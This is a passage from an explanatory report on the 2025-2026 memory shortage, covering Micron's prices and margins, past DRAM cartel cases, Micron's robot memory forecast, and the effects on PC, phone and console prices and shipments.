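| December 2025–February 2026 | mid-60s | high 70s |
| March–May 2026 | low 60s | mid-80s |
| June–August 2026 | high teens | about 30% |
| Price after four quarters | about 3.8 times | about 4.9 times |

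DRAM made up roughly four-fifths of Micron's revenue at the start, so the average price rose about fourfold, close to the estimate from margins. This suggests that the cost per bit fell by a few percent and Micron sold about 20% more memory. Both methods measure the average price per bit, which also rises when Micron sells more of its expensive products, so the price of any one chip may have risen less.

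Murphy gave the spring figure for NAND on Micron's June call. *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026) puts it at around 80%. Murphy's figure fits the accounts better, since NAND revenue doubled that quarter while shipments grew only about 5%.

NAND's gross margin rose more than DRAM's. Ansari and Garg report gross profit of $27.3 billion on $31.3 billion of DRAM sales in the spring, a margin of 87%, and $7.9 billion on $9.9 billion of NAND sales, a margin of 80%. The growth rates they report imply that margins a year earlier were about 47% for DRAM and only about 15% for NAND. NAND had barely paid for Micron's research then, but by the spring it was more profitable than DRAM had been in any earlier boom.

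Prices rose by a much smaller percentage in the summer of 2026 than in the spring, after Micron told investors in June to expect a "meaningful moderation", but they were rising from a much higher level. DRAM that sold for $100 in the summer of 2025 sold for about $320 by the spring of 2026, so an 18% rise added about $58 in one quarter, more than half the original price.

The constant-cost method does not work for the next quarter. Applied to Micron's guidance, it implies that prices would fall 5% while weekly shipments jumped 29%. No memory maker can add that much output in three months, and Swain reports that TrendForce expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise another 10–15% between October and December. If Micron's average price rose 10%, its cost per bit would have to rise about 16% to produce the margin it forecast. A larger share of HBM and the cost of starting up new production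 lines could explain part of that increase.

### Why phone and PC memory had the highest margin

Micron has four business units. The cloud memory unit sells HBM and serves the largest cloud companies, and the core data center unit sells to other data center customers. The third unit sells chips for phones and PCs, and the fourth sells chips for cars and industrial equipment. The table gives each unit's operating margin, which is the share of revenue left after production costs, research and overheads.

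| Unit | Revenue, June–August 2026 | Operating margin a year earlier | Operating margin, March–May 2026 | Operating margin, June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core data center | $18.0 billion | 25% | 83% | 85% |
| Cloud memory | $16.3 billion | 48% | 78% | 76% |
| Mobile and client (phones and PCs) | $13.1 billion | 29% | 86% | 88% |
| Automotive and embedded | $6.8 billion | 20% | 75% | 79% |

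Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* calls the phone and PC unit Micron's most profitable by margin. The unit's operating profit was about $11.5 billion, less than the core data center unit's roughly $15.3 billion and cloud memory's $12.4 billion.

Micron's phone and PC unit had the same gross margin as its core data center unit, 90%, so phone and PC makers did not clearly pay a bigger markup than everyone else. The phone and PC unit had a higher operating margin than the core data center unit because research and overheads took only about two cents of each dollar of its revenue, compared with five cents in the core data center unit. In cloud memory they took seven. Micron spends heavily on developing HBM and qualifying it with customers, and an ordinary phone or laptop chip needs less of that work.

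Surprisingly, cloud memory, the unit closest to the AI boom, had the lowest margin of Micron's four units in the summer of 2026, after having by far the highest a year earlier. Its margin fell slightly from the previous quarter, while the other three rose. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) attributes the record company-wide margin to rising memory prices in general. This is a better explanation than data centers' demand for HBM, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron Q4 2026 Earnings* (2026) credits, because the unit that sells HBM was lowering the average.

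HBM missed much of that rise because Micron had agreed its 2026 HBM prices by December 2025, before the steepest increases, while conventional DRAM prices kept rising every quarter. AI indirectly caused the high margins on phone memory, because demand for AI memory used wafers that would otherwise have made more phone memory. 박 reports that Micron expects the profitability gap between HBM and conventional DRAM to narrow as its higher 2027 HBM prices take effect.

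The phone and PC unit was also the only one that shipped less memory than in the previous quarter, Tom's Hardware reports. Its shipments had already fallen in the spring. Its revenue still rose 14%. If its prices rose by about 20%, it shipped roughly 5% less memory in total and about 12% less per week, because the quarter had an extra week.

When a seller cannot fill its orders, its margin can rise even as its shipments fall. Micron can drop the customers who pay least and keep those who pay most, which raises the average price. On the June call, Murphy attributed the unit's higher margin mainly to prices and partly to a more favorable mix of products. Some phone and PC makers were also buying less because of the price, and Micron's figures do not separate the orders it turned away from those that customers never placed.

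Micron sends much of its memory elsewhere even though it can earn an 88% margin on memory for phones and PCs. A maker short of cleanroom space cares about profit per wafer, which margin does not show because it is a percentage of the selling price. It also cares about which customers will still be buying in 2030. And if Micron moved a large amount of memory back to phones and PCs, the price of that memory would fall.

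### Other makers' margins

Micron's competitors sell into the same market, so their profits rose too. SK hynix had an operating margin of 58% in the last three months of 2025, when the steep increases were just beginning. Micron's margin over the same period was about 56%. Because its quarters do not match the calendar, this estimate combines two-thirds of its autumn quarter with a third of its winter quarter.

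Samsung's chip division made 16.4 trillion won on revenue of 44 trillion won in the same period, a margin of 37%. Its memory business alone had a higher margin, because the division also includes a loss-making business that manufactures chips for other companies. Sandisk, which sells only NAND, had an operating margin of a little over a third. NAND started from a much lower margin than DRAM, and its largest price increases came later.

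In the months that followed, the industry's revenue grew far faster than its output. The other makers' costs cannot have risen as fast as their revenue, so their margins in the summer of 2026 were probably very high too. SK hynix sells more HBM at prices set in advance, which would have held its margin down somewhat.

### Whether the makers are holding back supply

Three companies sell most of the world's DRAM, and all of them profit from a shortage. Customers naturally suspect them of keeping memory scarce on purpose, and they have some reason to, given the industry's history.

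Between 1999 and 2002, DRAM makers secretly coordinated the prices they charged large computer companies, including Dell, Compaq and Apple. In the United States, four of them pleaded guilty between 2004 and 2006 and paid fines: Infineon $160 million, Hynix $185 million, Samsung $300 million and Elpida $84 million. Several of their executives went to prison. Micron took part in the scheme, but it cooperated with the investigation in return for amnesty and paid no criminal fine. One of its sales managers pleaded guilty to obstructing the inquiry by altering notes. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine makers a total of €331 million for the same cartel and also gave Micron immunity.

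That case was about prices. An accusation American buyers made in 2018, after an earlier boom, fits today's market better. They sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for allegedly coordinating to slow the growth of supply in 2016 and 2017, citing the companies' public remarks about discipline. A federal court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. American law forbids competitors to agree on output but does not require a company to build a factory. The judges found that the buyers had described companies behaving alike, which three companies watching the same market might do without any agreement.

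An example shows why an agreement would matter. Suppose the industry sells 100 units of memory at $100 each. Micron makes 20 of them at a cost of $13 each, for a margin of 87%. It then makes one more unit, and the extra supply lowers the market price by 3%, to $97.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron's gross profit | $1,740 | $1,764 | +$24 |
| Other makers' revenue | $8,000 | $7,760 | −$240 |

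When Micron makes one extra unit, it gains a little and its competitors lose ten times as much. Each maker has the same reason to expand, but all of them are worse off if they all do, which a cartel would prevent. If the extra unit lowered the price by more than about 4%, however, Micron would lose money on it too and would have a reason to hold back on its own. Prices can be that sensitive in a severe shortage, so even proof that Micron was restraining its output would not establish a conspiracy.

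The makers reply that they cannot increase supply faster. Mehrotra told analysts in June that supply was falling short "despite our comprehensive efforts to increase supply". Given how long a fab takes to build, this is convincing for 2026 and 2027. Micron also does not seem to be withholding finished chips. Its inventory was worth $8.6 billion at the end of May 2026, barely more than the $8.4 billion of August 2025. Micron values inventory at production cost, so higher selling prices do not distort the comparison.

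The industry's repeated gluts also suggest that its members cannot easily control supply. If they could reliably limit each other's output, they would not have lost billions of dollars in 2023. CXMT makes control harder still, because it is expanding quickly and would gain if the other three held back.

Supply after 2027 is less certain and depends on what the makers do with their profits. Micron put 79% of its operating cash flow into new buildings and equipment in fiscal 2025, but 31%, or about $27 billion out of $90 billion, in fiscal 2026. It could not have spent the rest on fabs in a single year, and it plans to roughly double its investment in fiscal 2027. Still, Murphy described that investment in June as "disciplined", and Ansari and Garg also saw discipline in a fiscal 2026 budget slightly smaller than analysts had expected. Murphy also said that Micron intends to pay more to shareholders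 from December 9, 2026, the second anniversary of its subsidy agreements with the US government, and eventually to give them all of its excess cash.

Shareholders who remember 2023 will welcome that caution, and a company acting entirely alone could have good reason for it. Customers will be able to judge it better in 2028, when Micron's first Idaho fab should be producing in volume. If Micron then leaves finished cleanrooms partly empty while customers still receive half of what they ask for, it will no longer be able to attribute the shortfall to construction.

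## Micron's estimate that robots will need over 200GB each

Several of Micron's new fabs will reach full production around 2030 or later, when AI data centers may be adding memory more slowly than they are now. On the September 30 call, Mehrotra named self-driving cars and humanoid robots, which the industry calls "physical AI", as another source of demand for those years. Reports the next day said robots could need more than 200 GB of DRAM each by 2030, but Micron's claim was more limited.

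### What Micron said

Mehrotra gave the 200 GB figure for cars. According to 鲍, he said that cars with Level 4 autonomy or higher, which can drive without a person ready to take over, typically have more than 200 GB of memory and several terabytes of storage. Both figures are more than ten times those of today's cars with driver assistance. He expected humanoid robots to need about as much as self-driving cars.

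The estimate therefore covers humanoids with powerful computers, not factory arms or robot vacuum cleaners. These humanoids could also need more than 200 GB, since Mehrotra described that amount as the least that such a car typically has.

The 2030 date comes from a separate statement that physical AI would become an important driver of memory demand by the end of the decade. TechRadar's *Fed up of AI eating all the RAM?* combines the date with the 200GB estimate in its headline, which describes robots using "200GB+ of memory per unit come 2030". TechSpot's *Micron says robots will keep RAM prices high* (2026) goes further, reporting that Micron expects robots to drive more memory demand than AI data centers. Mehrotra's prepared remarks on physical AI don't compare it with data centers, and no forecast of robot sales comes close to supporting that claim for this decade.

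In March, Micron gave a higher figure for cars, saying that Level 4 cars required over 300 GB, compared with about 16 GB in the average car. It expected a humanoid to have a computer that "rivals that of a high-end L4-capable automobile". The two figures don't strictly conflict, because both are minimums, but a third less memory per machine makes a large difference to any forecast. Gasgoo's *A humanoid robot's storage needs match those of ten smart cars* (2026) reports a third estimate from Micron executives, that a humanoid needs roughly ten times as much as a car with advanced driver assistance.

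### What would fill 200 GB

Many humanoid developers use a vision-language-action model to turn camera images and spoken instructions into movements. It works much like a language model but produces motor commands. Current models are small. Nvidia's GR00T N1 has about 2 billion weights, π0 from the American company Physical Intelligence has 3.3 billion, and Helix from the robot maker Figure has 7 billion. At two bytes per weight, they take up 4 to 14 GB.

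Camera images take up about as much memory. An uncompressed high-definition frame is 6.2 MB, so eight cameras at 30 frames a second produce 1.5 GB every second. A robot that keeps the last ten seconds of images, perhaps to remember where it put a cup, needs 15 GB. Gasgoo also mentions hundreds of sensors for touch, force and posture, but these add very little. Three hundred sensors that each send a four-byte reading a thousand times a second produce about 1 MB a second.

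The robot may also need a larger model for planning. If someone asks it to clear the dishes, the planning model works out the steps and passes them one at a time to the model that controls movement. The table shows how much memory a robot would need if its planning model were the size of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Use | Example | DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Movement model | 7 billion weights at two bytes each | 14 GB |
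| Camera images | 8 cameras, 10 seconds | 15 GB |
| Planning model | 70.6 billion weights at one byte each | 71 GB |
| Planning model's cache | 32,000 tokens | 10 GB |
| Maps and other software | rough guess | 10 GB |
| Total | | 120 GB |

If the planning model used two bytes per weight, the total would be about 190 GB. Without a planning model, the robot would need only about 40 GB. Micron's estimate is therefore reasonable for a humanoid that carries a large planning model on board, and several times too high for one that doesn't.

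A robot also has to read its memory quickly enough to act. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, its main computer for humanoids, reads about 273 GB a second. At that speed, a model that updates the robot's movements ten times a second can use at most 27 GB of weights. The 71 GB planning model would take a quarter of a second to produce each token, so a plan of 50 tokens would take 13 seconds. Newer designs that use only some of their weights for each token would be faster.

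Faster memory uses more power, which is scarce in a battery-powered machine. *Micron develops robot memory as Samsung, SK Hynix target physical AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Micron is developing a memory architecture for humanoids that have to process sensor data within this limit. Low-power DRAM uses very roughly 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to read a bit, so reading 2 TB a second would take about 64 watts. NEO, a household humanoid from the company 1X, has a battery of about 840 watt-hours that lasts around four hours. That gives it an average of 210 watts for everything, including its motors.

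### Robots on sale in 2026

Humanoids already on the market have less memory than Micron's estimate, and most have far less.

| Humanoid | Onboard AI computer | DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, research version | Nvidia Jetson Orin NX | 16 GB |
| Booster T1 | Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin | 32 GB |
| 1X NEO | Nvidia Jetson Thor | up to 128 GB |

The G1 has about as much memory as an ordinary laptop. Nvidia released Thor in August 2025, and its largest version has 128 GB, twice the maximum of its predecessor, AGX Orin. Another doubling would bring it to 256 GB, so an expensive humanoid could well have over 200 GB by 2030. The average humanoid is much less likely to have that much, because cheaper models sell in larger numbers and often have smaller computers.

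### How much memory robots would take

Few companies sell humanoids in large numbers yet. Research firms' estimates of worldwide shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000 (Omdia) to about 18,000 (IDC). TrendForce expected more than 50,000 in 2026. TechSpot gives a range of 250,000 to 1.2 million for 2030. The lower figure matches a forecast that Goldman Sachs published in early 2024, before most of today's models went on sale.

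For comparison, Micron's figures imply that the average PC has 16 GB of DRAM. About 280 million PCs were sold in 2025, and Micron expected sales to fall by a low-double-digit percentage in 2026, which would leave about 250 million.

The table's last column compares each total with the world's current DRAM output. At $1.90 a gigabit, the industry's revenue of $192.6 billion for July to September 2026 works out to about 12.7 billion GB, or 51 billion GB a year.

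| | Units a year | DRAM in each | Total DRAM | Share of current output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, 2026 | 50,000 | 200 GB | 10 million GB | 0.02% |
| Humanoids, 2030 (low forecast) | 250,000 | 200 GB | 50 million GB | 0.1% |
| Humanoids, 2030 (high forecast) | 1.2 million | 200 GB | 240 million GB | 0.5% |
| PCs, 2026 | 250 million | 16 GB | 4 billion GB | 8% |

Robot makers would have to sell 20 million humanoids a year, each with 200 GB, to use as much DRAM as PCs do now. Those sales would be about 17 times the high forecast for 2030. The first row greatly overstates current demand, because few of the humanoids sold in 2026 have close to 200 GB.

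Storage is similar. If each robot had 4 TB of NAND, 1.2 million robots would need 4.8 million TB, which would fit on about 39,000 of the 122 TB drives Micron sells to data centers.

### Robots and the shortage of 2027 and 2028

Robots will have almost no effect on the shortage in those two years. If sales grew by the same percentage each year from 50,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, they would reach about 245,000 in 2028. At 200 GB each, those robots would need 49 million GB of DRAM, about as much as the low-power memory in 900 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks.

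The shortage is far larger than that. In August, Mehrotra told CNBC that demand for memory chips was 50% higher than supply, TechSpot reports. At the current rate of output, the gap would be about 25 billion GB of DRAM a year, and the robots of 2028 would widen it by 0.2%. Gasgoo also considers near-term robot sales too small to change the balance of supply and demand, although its article is otherwise enthusiastic about Micron's forecast.

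Companies also need data center memory to train the models that control robots, and they need it before they sell many robots. But data center orders already include that demand, so adding it to the robot total would count it twice.

The shortage is more likely to hold back robots than robots are to worsen the shortage. A young robot company orders little memory and has less to offer a supplier than a cloud company does. Unless it already has a contract, it has to compete for the 2027 Micron output that other customers have not reserved.

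### After 2030

Robots could matter much more in the following decade. If humanoid sales reached 1.2 million in 2030 and then doubled every year, they would pass 19 million in 2034. At 200 GB each, those robots would together need nearly as much DRAM as today's PCs. In March, Micron described robotics as a "20-year growth vector" and said it expected robotics to become one of the largest product categories in technology.

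Morgan Stanley forecasts 930 million humanoids by 2050, according to TechSpot, but that figure counts robots in use rather than annual sales. If each lasted ten years, makers would sell about 93 million a year. At 200 GB each, they would need 19 billion GB of DRAM, more than a third of what the world makes now. But if DRAM output grew by even 10% a year until 2050, it would be nearly ten times as large, and the robots would use only about 4% of it. Each robot would probably need far more than 200 GB for robots to account for a large share of demand in 2050.

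Cars will probably add to memory demand sooner than robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and raising the average from 16 GB to 32 GB would take another 1.4 billion GB of DRAM, six times as much as 1.2 million humanoids would need. Wider use of driver assistance and larger screens could bring about that increase even without self-driving cars. Micron's forecast that physical AI will be an important source of demand by the end of the decade therefore depends mostly on cars. Even so, the extra memory would be only about 3% of current DRAM output.

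Micron also has a commercial reason to talk about robots now. It is building plants whose output it will need to sell in the 2030s, and investors worry about what will happen to memory prices when spending on AI data centers slows. Gasgoo similarly says that robots would make Micron less dependent on any one market. Still, Micron is acting on the forecast to some extent. According to 鲍, several makers of robots or self-driving systems are already testing samples of Micron's next products, and Samsung and SK hynix are also developing memory for robots.

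### What could keep the figure below 200 GB

Robot makers may not need large models on board. Helix controls a humanoid's whole upper body with 7 billion weights, and the techniques that shrink language models also work on robots' models. At half a byte per weight, which often reduces accuracy a little, the planning model in the example above would take 35 GB instead of 71. Developers might use the memory they save for a better model, as cloud companies tend to do, but a robot's limited power and memory-reading speed make that harder.

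A robot can also leave the planning to a data center. Gasgoo argues that network delays make fine hand movements impossible this way, but a robot can split the work with the data center. In 2025 Google DeepMind ran the larger part of its Gemini Robotics model in a data center, which responded in under 160 milliseconds, and a smaller part on the robot. The larger part planned a short series of movements, so the robot could keep moving while it waited for the next one. The robot still adjusted its movements 50 times a second. A robot that works alone in a tunnel or has to catch a falling glass would need more of its model on board.

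Running the planning model remotely moves some of the memory into data centers but reduces the total, because many robots can share one copy of the weights. If 50 robots shared the 71 GB model, each would need 1.4 GB for its share of the weights and 10 GB for its cache, or about 12 GB of HBM. HBM takes more than three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, so making that 12 GB would take as much capacity as making at least 36 GB of ordinary DRAM. Running the model on board would take 81 GB per robot.

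The price of memory gives robot makers a strong reason to use less of it. At the average DRAM price for the third quarter of 2026, 200 GB would cost about $3,000. NEO sells for $20,000, so its maker might be able to absorb that cost. Unitree launched a smaller humanoid, the R1, at about $5,900 in 2025, so the memory would equal about half its price.

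## What the shortage means for PCs, phones and game consoles

Makers of PCs, phones and game consoles were already selling tens of millions of machines a month when memory prices jumped in late 2025, so they could not design around expensive memory the way robot makers, who have few products on the market, still can. Ehsan's *HP Earnings* (2026) reports that at HP, the world's second-largest PC maker, memory rose from 15% to 40% of the cost of a PC's parts in a year.

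### From the parts bill to the price tag

Suppose the parts for a laptop cost its maker $500 in autumn 2025. Memory, which here probably includes the solid-state drive, made up 15% of that, or $75, and the other parts cost $425. If the other parts still cost $425 a year later and memory makes up 40% of the bill, memory costs $283 and the total is $708. Memory would then cost 3.8 times as much as before, close to the roughly fourfold rise in Micron's average prices over the same period.

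The maker now has to decide who pays the extra $208. Suppose it used to sell the laptop to shops for $650, spent $112 on assembly, shipping and support, and kept $38, a margin of 5.8%. HP's PC division had the same operating margin a year ago, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026). The table shows the maker's main options.

| Maker's choice | Price to shops | Change in price | Profit per laptop |
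|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | $650 | | $38 |
| Keep the old price | $650 | 0% | −$170 |
| Accept a margin of 3.0% | $846 | +30% | $25 |
| Add the full extra cost | $858 | +32% | $38 |
| Halve the memory and storage | $717 | +10% | $38 |

If the maker keeps the old price, it will lose more than four times what it used to earn on each laptop. Raising the price by the full $208 protects that profit, but some customers will leave. Halving the memory limits the price increase to 10%, but the buyer pays more for a worse laptop. A maker with a new product can also postpone the launch and hope that memory gets cheaper.

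HP's margin did fall to 3.0% in the quarter that ended on October 31, 2026. Its PC revenue rose 14% even though it shipped 29% fewer PCs, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026). Revenue per PC therefore rose about 61%, far more than the example suggests. Much of the difference must come from HP selling fewer cheap PCs, since its revenue from businesses grew 23% and its revenue from consumers fell 7%.

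HP earned about 17% less operating profit per PC, even though its revenue per PC rose 61%. Micron, by contrast, had an operating margin of 88% on phone and PC memory that summer. PC makers have raised prices sharply, but memory makers have received most of the extra money.

Memory costs rose more than forecasters expected. In February 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that memory would peak at 23% of the cost of a PC's parts, up from 16% in 2025. HP had said one day earlier that memory already made up 35% of the cost of its PC parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *2026 will bring sharpest PC declines in over a decade* (2026). HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, told analysts in August that the company's memory costs would keep rising in its 2027 fiscal year, though more slowly, as Alspach (2026) reports in *HP Expects 'Slower Rate' Of Memory Cost Increases From Now On*.

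### PCs

PC shipments rose 3% in the first quarter of 2026 because buyers tried to get ahead of price increases, according to *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) by IDC, a research firm that counts device shipments. IDC then recorded a 4.9% fall in the second quarter, the first after nine quarters of growth. *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) reports that revenue still rose because makers were raising prices.

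The decline was much steeper in the third quarter, when PC shipments fell 22.4% from a year earlier to 55.4 million, according to Gartner figures in Gibson's *PC shipments fall to Q1 2023 levels* (2026). Gartner analyst Namrata Banerjee said that DRAM had cost PC makers five times as much in the second quarter as a year before, and that they had passed the increase on. The drop in sales therefore came about three months after the makers' higher costs. Shipments were last this low in early 2023, when warehouses were full of unsold PCs. This time, makers were short of parts and many customers could not afford the PCs that were available.

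The six largest makers all shipped fewer PCs. HP's shipments fell the most, by 30.9%, which Gartner attributes partly to HP's reliance on price-sensitive customers. Apple's fell the least, by 7.1%. In March, Apple had launched the MacBook Neo, a $599 laptop with 8 GB of memory. IDC says some low-cost laptops stayed on sale because other makers had to respond to it.

IDC forecast in June that the average selling price of a PC would rise 17% in 2026, as Gartner had in February. Both forecasts are below the roughly 30% in the laptop example. An average for the whole year includes PCs that makers built with cheaper memory and sold in the spring, as well as expensive PCs, in which memory is a smaller part of the cost. In December IDC forecast a further rise of 15.7% in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). If both IDC forecasts are right, the average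 PC will cost 35% more in 2027 than in 2025.

Forecasts for PC shipments have worsened during the year. In February Gartner expected 10.4% fewer PCs to ship in 2026 than in 2025, and in June IDC expected 11.3% fewer. In December IDC forecast a fall of 13.9% in 2026, to 255 million, and another 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, which would be the lowest total since 2005. According to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026), IDC expects growth of only 4.0% in 2028, which would leave the market about a fifth smaller than in 2025. Martindale (2026) reported in July, in *U.S PC shipments drop 7%, market isn't expected to bounce back*, that the research firm Omdia did not expect the American PC market to recover until 2029.

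Cheap PCs are disappearing fastest. In March, Omdia calculated that ordinary amounts of memory and storage cost $90 to $165 more per PC than in early 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *PC Shipments Forecast to Decline 12 Percent in 2026*. That adds at least 30% to the cost of a $300 PC but no more than 14% to a $1,200 one. Omdia expected shipments of Chrome devices, which are mostly cheap laptops for schools, to fall 28% in 2026, while shipments of PCs priced at $900 or more might still grow modestly. Gartner expects PCs under $500 to disappear by 2028.

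Gangwar reports that IDC points to laptops with 16 GB of memory still on sale for under $500 this holiday season. At the average DRAM price for the third quarter, 16 GB costs about $243, nearly half the price of the whole laptop, so these laptops, or the memory in them, were probably bought earlier at lower prices.

Omdia warned that PC buyers were moving into higher price brackets without getting better configurations, and in March Ubrani and Reith (2026), at IDC, expected makers to offer lower specifications. Average selling prices don't account for such changes. If a laptop still sells for $700 but comes with 8 GB of memory instead of 16 GB, its price hasn't risen in the statistics. Many thin laptops also have soldered memory, so the owner can't add more when it gets cheaper.

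Some people are keeping their old machines. In February, Gartner expected consumers to use their PCs 20% longer and businesses 15% longer by the end of 2026. At that rate, a consumer who would have replaced a PC after five years would keep it for six. Gartner is concerned about security because older devices eventually stop receiving updates.

### Phones

Phone makers can't sell a phone without memory, and the cheapest models already had very little. The table estimates the cost of memory in three typical phones, using the average DRAM price for the third quarter of 2026 and an assumed price of a quarter of that a year earlier. The dollar amounts are rough because phone memory has its own price, and they exclude storage, which would add to them.

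| Phone | DRAM | Cost of DRAM a year earlier | Cost in Jul–Sep 2026 | Increase as a share of the phone's old price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 4 GB | $15 | $61 | 46% |
| $300 | 8 GB | $30 | $122 | 30% |
| $1,000 | 12 GB | $46 | $182 | 14% |

The maker of a $1,000 phone pays three times as much in added memory costs as the maker of a $100 phone, but it can cover them from its large margin or with a price increase that few customers will notice in their monthly installments. The maker of the $100 phone earns perhaps a few dollars on each one, so it has to raise the price by nearly half or stop making the phone.

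Makers shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, but in the second quarter of 2026 shipments in that tier were down almost 60% from a year earlier, according to *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. IDC had previously forecast 285 million for 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026), but Gangwar takes that number to be a forecast for 2026.

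The whole decline in these forecasts is in phones under $200. IDC expects makers to ship about 314 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025, with shipments under $200 falling by 353 million. Shipments above $200 would therefore rise by about 39 million. Some of those are better phones that people have had to spend more than they wanted to buy. Others are surely the same sort of phone that cost $180 in 2025 and now costs $220, so the drop in shipments under $200 overstates how many people will go without a phone.

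IDC expects the average phone to sell for $682 in 2027, up from about $455 in 2025. As GeekRadar explains, an average can rise even if no phone gets more expensive, because the cheap ones drop out of the calculation. For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose phones under $200 sold for $130 on average in 2025, which means the rest averaged about $690. With those prices unchanged and IDC's mix of phones for 2027, the overall average would be $585, so the changed mix would account for more than half of the increase. IDC's forecast that every major brand will raise prices by 10–30% is more useful to someone choosing a particular model.

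Research firms agree about 2026 but disagree about 2027. *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline* (Singh, 2026) reports Counterpoint's count for the third quarter, the lowest in 14 years. The table compares the annual forecasts. The August figure for 2027 is calculated from the 72 million phones that IDC cut from its forecast in December.

| Change in phone shipments | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
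|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, August 2026 | −16.7% | about −3% | |
| Counterpoint, November 2026 | −13.9% | −6% | +6% |
| IDC, December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% | +3.1% |

In August, IDC expected phone shipments to fall sharply in 2026 and then nearly stabilize. By December, its forecast for 2026 had improved slightly, but it expected a second double-digit fall in 2027. Counterpoint also became more pessimistic about 2027. Its analyst Yang Wang said that 2026 had been expected to be the low point until memory turned out tighter than forecast, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026). The two firms' forecasts for 2027 differ by about 70 million phones.

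The shortage's expected effect on phone shipments varies more by brand than by forecast. Counterpoint expects Apple's shipments to fall 1% in 2026 and 4% in 2027, and Samsung's to fall 1% and 3%. Apple gets priority from suppliers and sells many phones on installment plans, while Samsung makes its own memory. Counterpoint expects shipments to fall in both years for Chinese brands, which sell more cheap phones and depend more on poorer countries. The exception is Huawei, whose shipments it expects to grow 12% in 2026, helped by Chinese-made parts.

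GeekRadar reports that IDC expects phone shipments in 2027 to fall 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa but only 4.5% in Western Europe. For many people in poorer countries, a phone under $100 is their only computer, so they lose more when they can't buy one than a European does by keeping an iPhone for a fourth year.

Small makers also have trouble getting memory at any price. IDC (2026) warned in February that some were struggling to secure it or pay for it. Multiyear contracts have since favored the largest buyers, and by December IDC estimated that AI customers had reserved about half the available capacity, according to TechSpot. Phone makers have responded by dropping models and putting less memory in the rest. Counterpoint also expects more people to buy refurbished phones, which don't need new memory.

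### The end of Crucial

People who build or upgrade their own PCs buy memory separately, so they see the full increase in its price. In late November 2025, a 64 GB set of fast G.Skill DDR5 modules cost about $600 at the American retailer Newegg, more than a PlayStation 5 and up from a little over $200 a few months earlier. Industry prices then kept rising, with average increases of 47% for DRAM and 63% for NAND in the second quarter of 2026 alone, TechSpot reports. By the third quarter, the DRAM in such a set would have cost about $970 at the industry's average price, not counting the cost of assembling and selling the modules. Solid-state drive prices similarly follow the price of NAND.

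On December 3, 2025, just as memory prices began to rise sharply, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory modules and solid-state drives to consumers for 29 years. It kept shipping Crucial products until February 2026 and promised to honor their warranties. Sadana said Micron was closing the brand to improve supply for its larger, strategic customers in faster-growing markets, and attributed the surge in demand to AI data centers.

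Many PC enthusiasts accused Micron of abandoning consumers for AI companies. Christopher Moore, a marketing executive in Micron's phone and PC unit, responded in a January 2026 interview with the hardware site Wccftech. He argued that Micron still serves consumers, but through companies such as Dell and Asus that put its memory into the PCs they sell.

Micron's accounts support him on that point, since its phone and PC unit still brings in billions of dollars a quarter. But someone who wants to add 16 GB to a five-year-old desktop can't buy it from Micron as Dell can, and now has to choose among brands such as Corsair, Kingston and G.Skill. Unlike Crucial, whose parent company made its chips, these brands buy chips from memory makers and compete with other buyers for them.

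Micron's fabs kept running after it closed the brand, and it sold the chips to other customers, so the closure did not reduce the world's supply of memory. But it did move some memory from people who buy one module at a time to companies that sign multi-year supply contracts. Those individual buyers include people upgrading an old PC, which is the obvious alternative to buying a new one at a higher price.

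### Consoles now on sale

The PlayStation 5 has become more expensive since its launch, whereas consoles usually get cheaper as the chips inside them fall in price. The model with a disc drive launched at $500 in November 2020, and Sony raised its American price to $550 in August 2025 and $650 in April 2026. Console makers usually sell the hardware for little or no profit at launch and earn money from games and subscriptions.

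| Console | American price in January 2026 | Price after the 2026 increase | From | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5 Digital | $500 | $600 | April 2 | 20% |
| PlayStation 5 with disc drive | $550 | $650 | April 2 | 18% |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | $750 | $900 | April 2 | 20% |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | $450 | $500 | September 1 | 11% |

Microsoft had already raised the price of the Xbox Series X to $650 in October 2025, after an increase that May. It blamed the general economic environment. American tariffs were also raising costs at the time, and most of the rise in memory prices was still to come. Sony likewise attributed its April increase to pressures in the global economy and did not mention memory.

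Higher memory prices can easily explain an increase of this size, though. A PlayStation 5 has 16 GB of graphics DRAM. At the average DRAM price, 16 GB cost around $60 in the summer of 2025 and $243 a year later. Sony may pay much less than that, because graphics memory has its own price and Sony has its own contracts. Still, the increase of about $180 is more than the $100 Sony added to the price of the standard console, and it doesn't include the solid-state drive.

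In February 2026 Sony's finance chief, Lin Tao, told investors that the company had secured the minimum amount of memory it needed to get through the 2026 holiday season. She said Sony would limit the damage by earning more from existing PlayStation owners through games and online services. Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, said the same month that memory prices had not had much effect on that fiscal year's results but could hurt profits if they stayed high. Three months later, when the Switch 2 was less than a year old, Nintendo announced the console's price increase.

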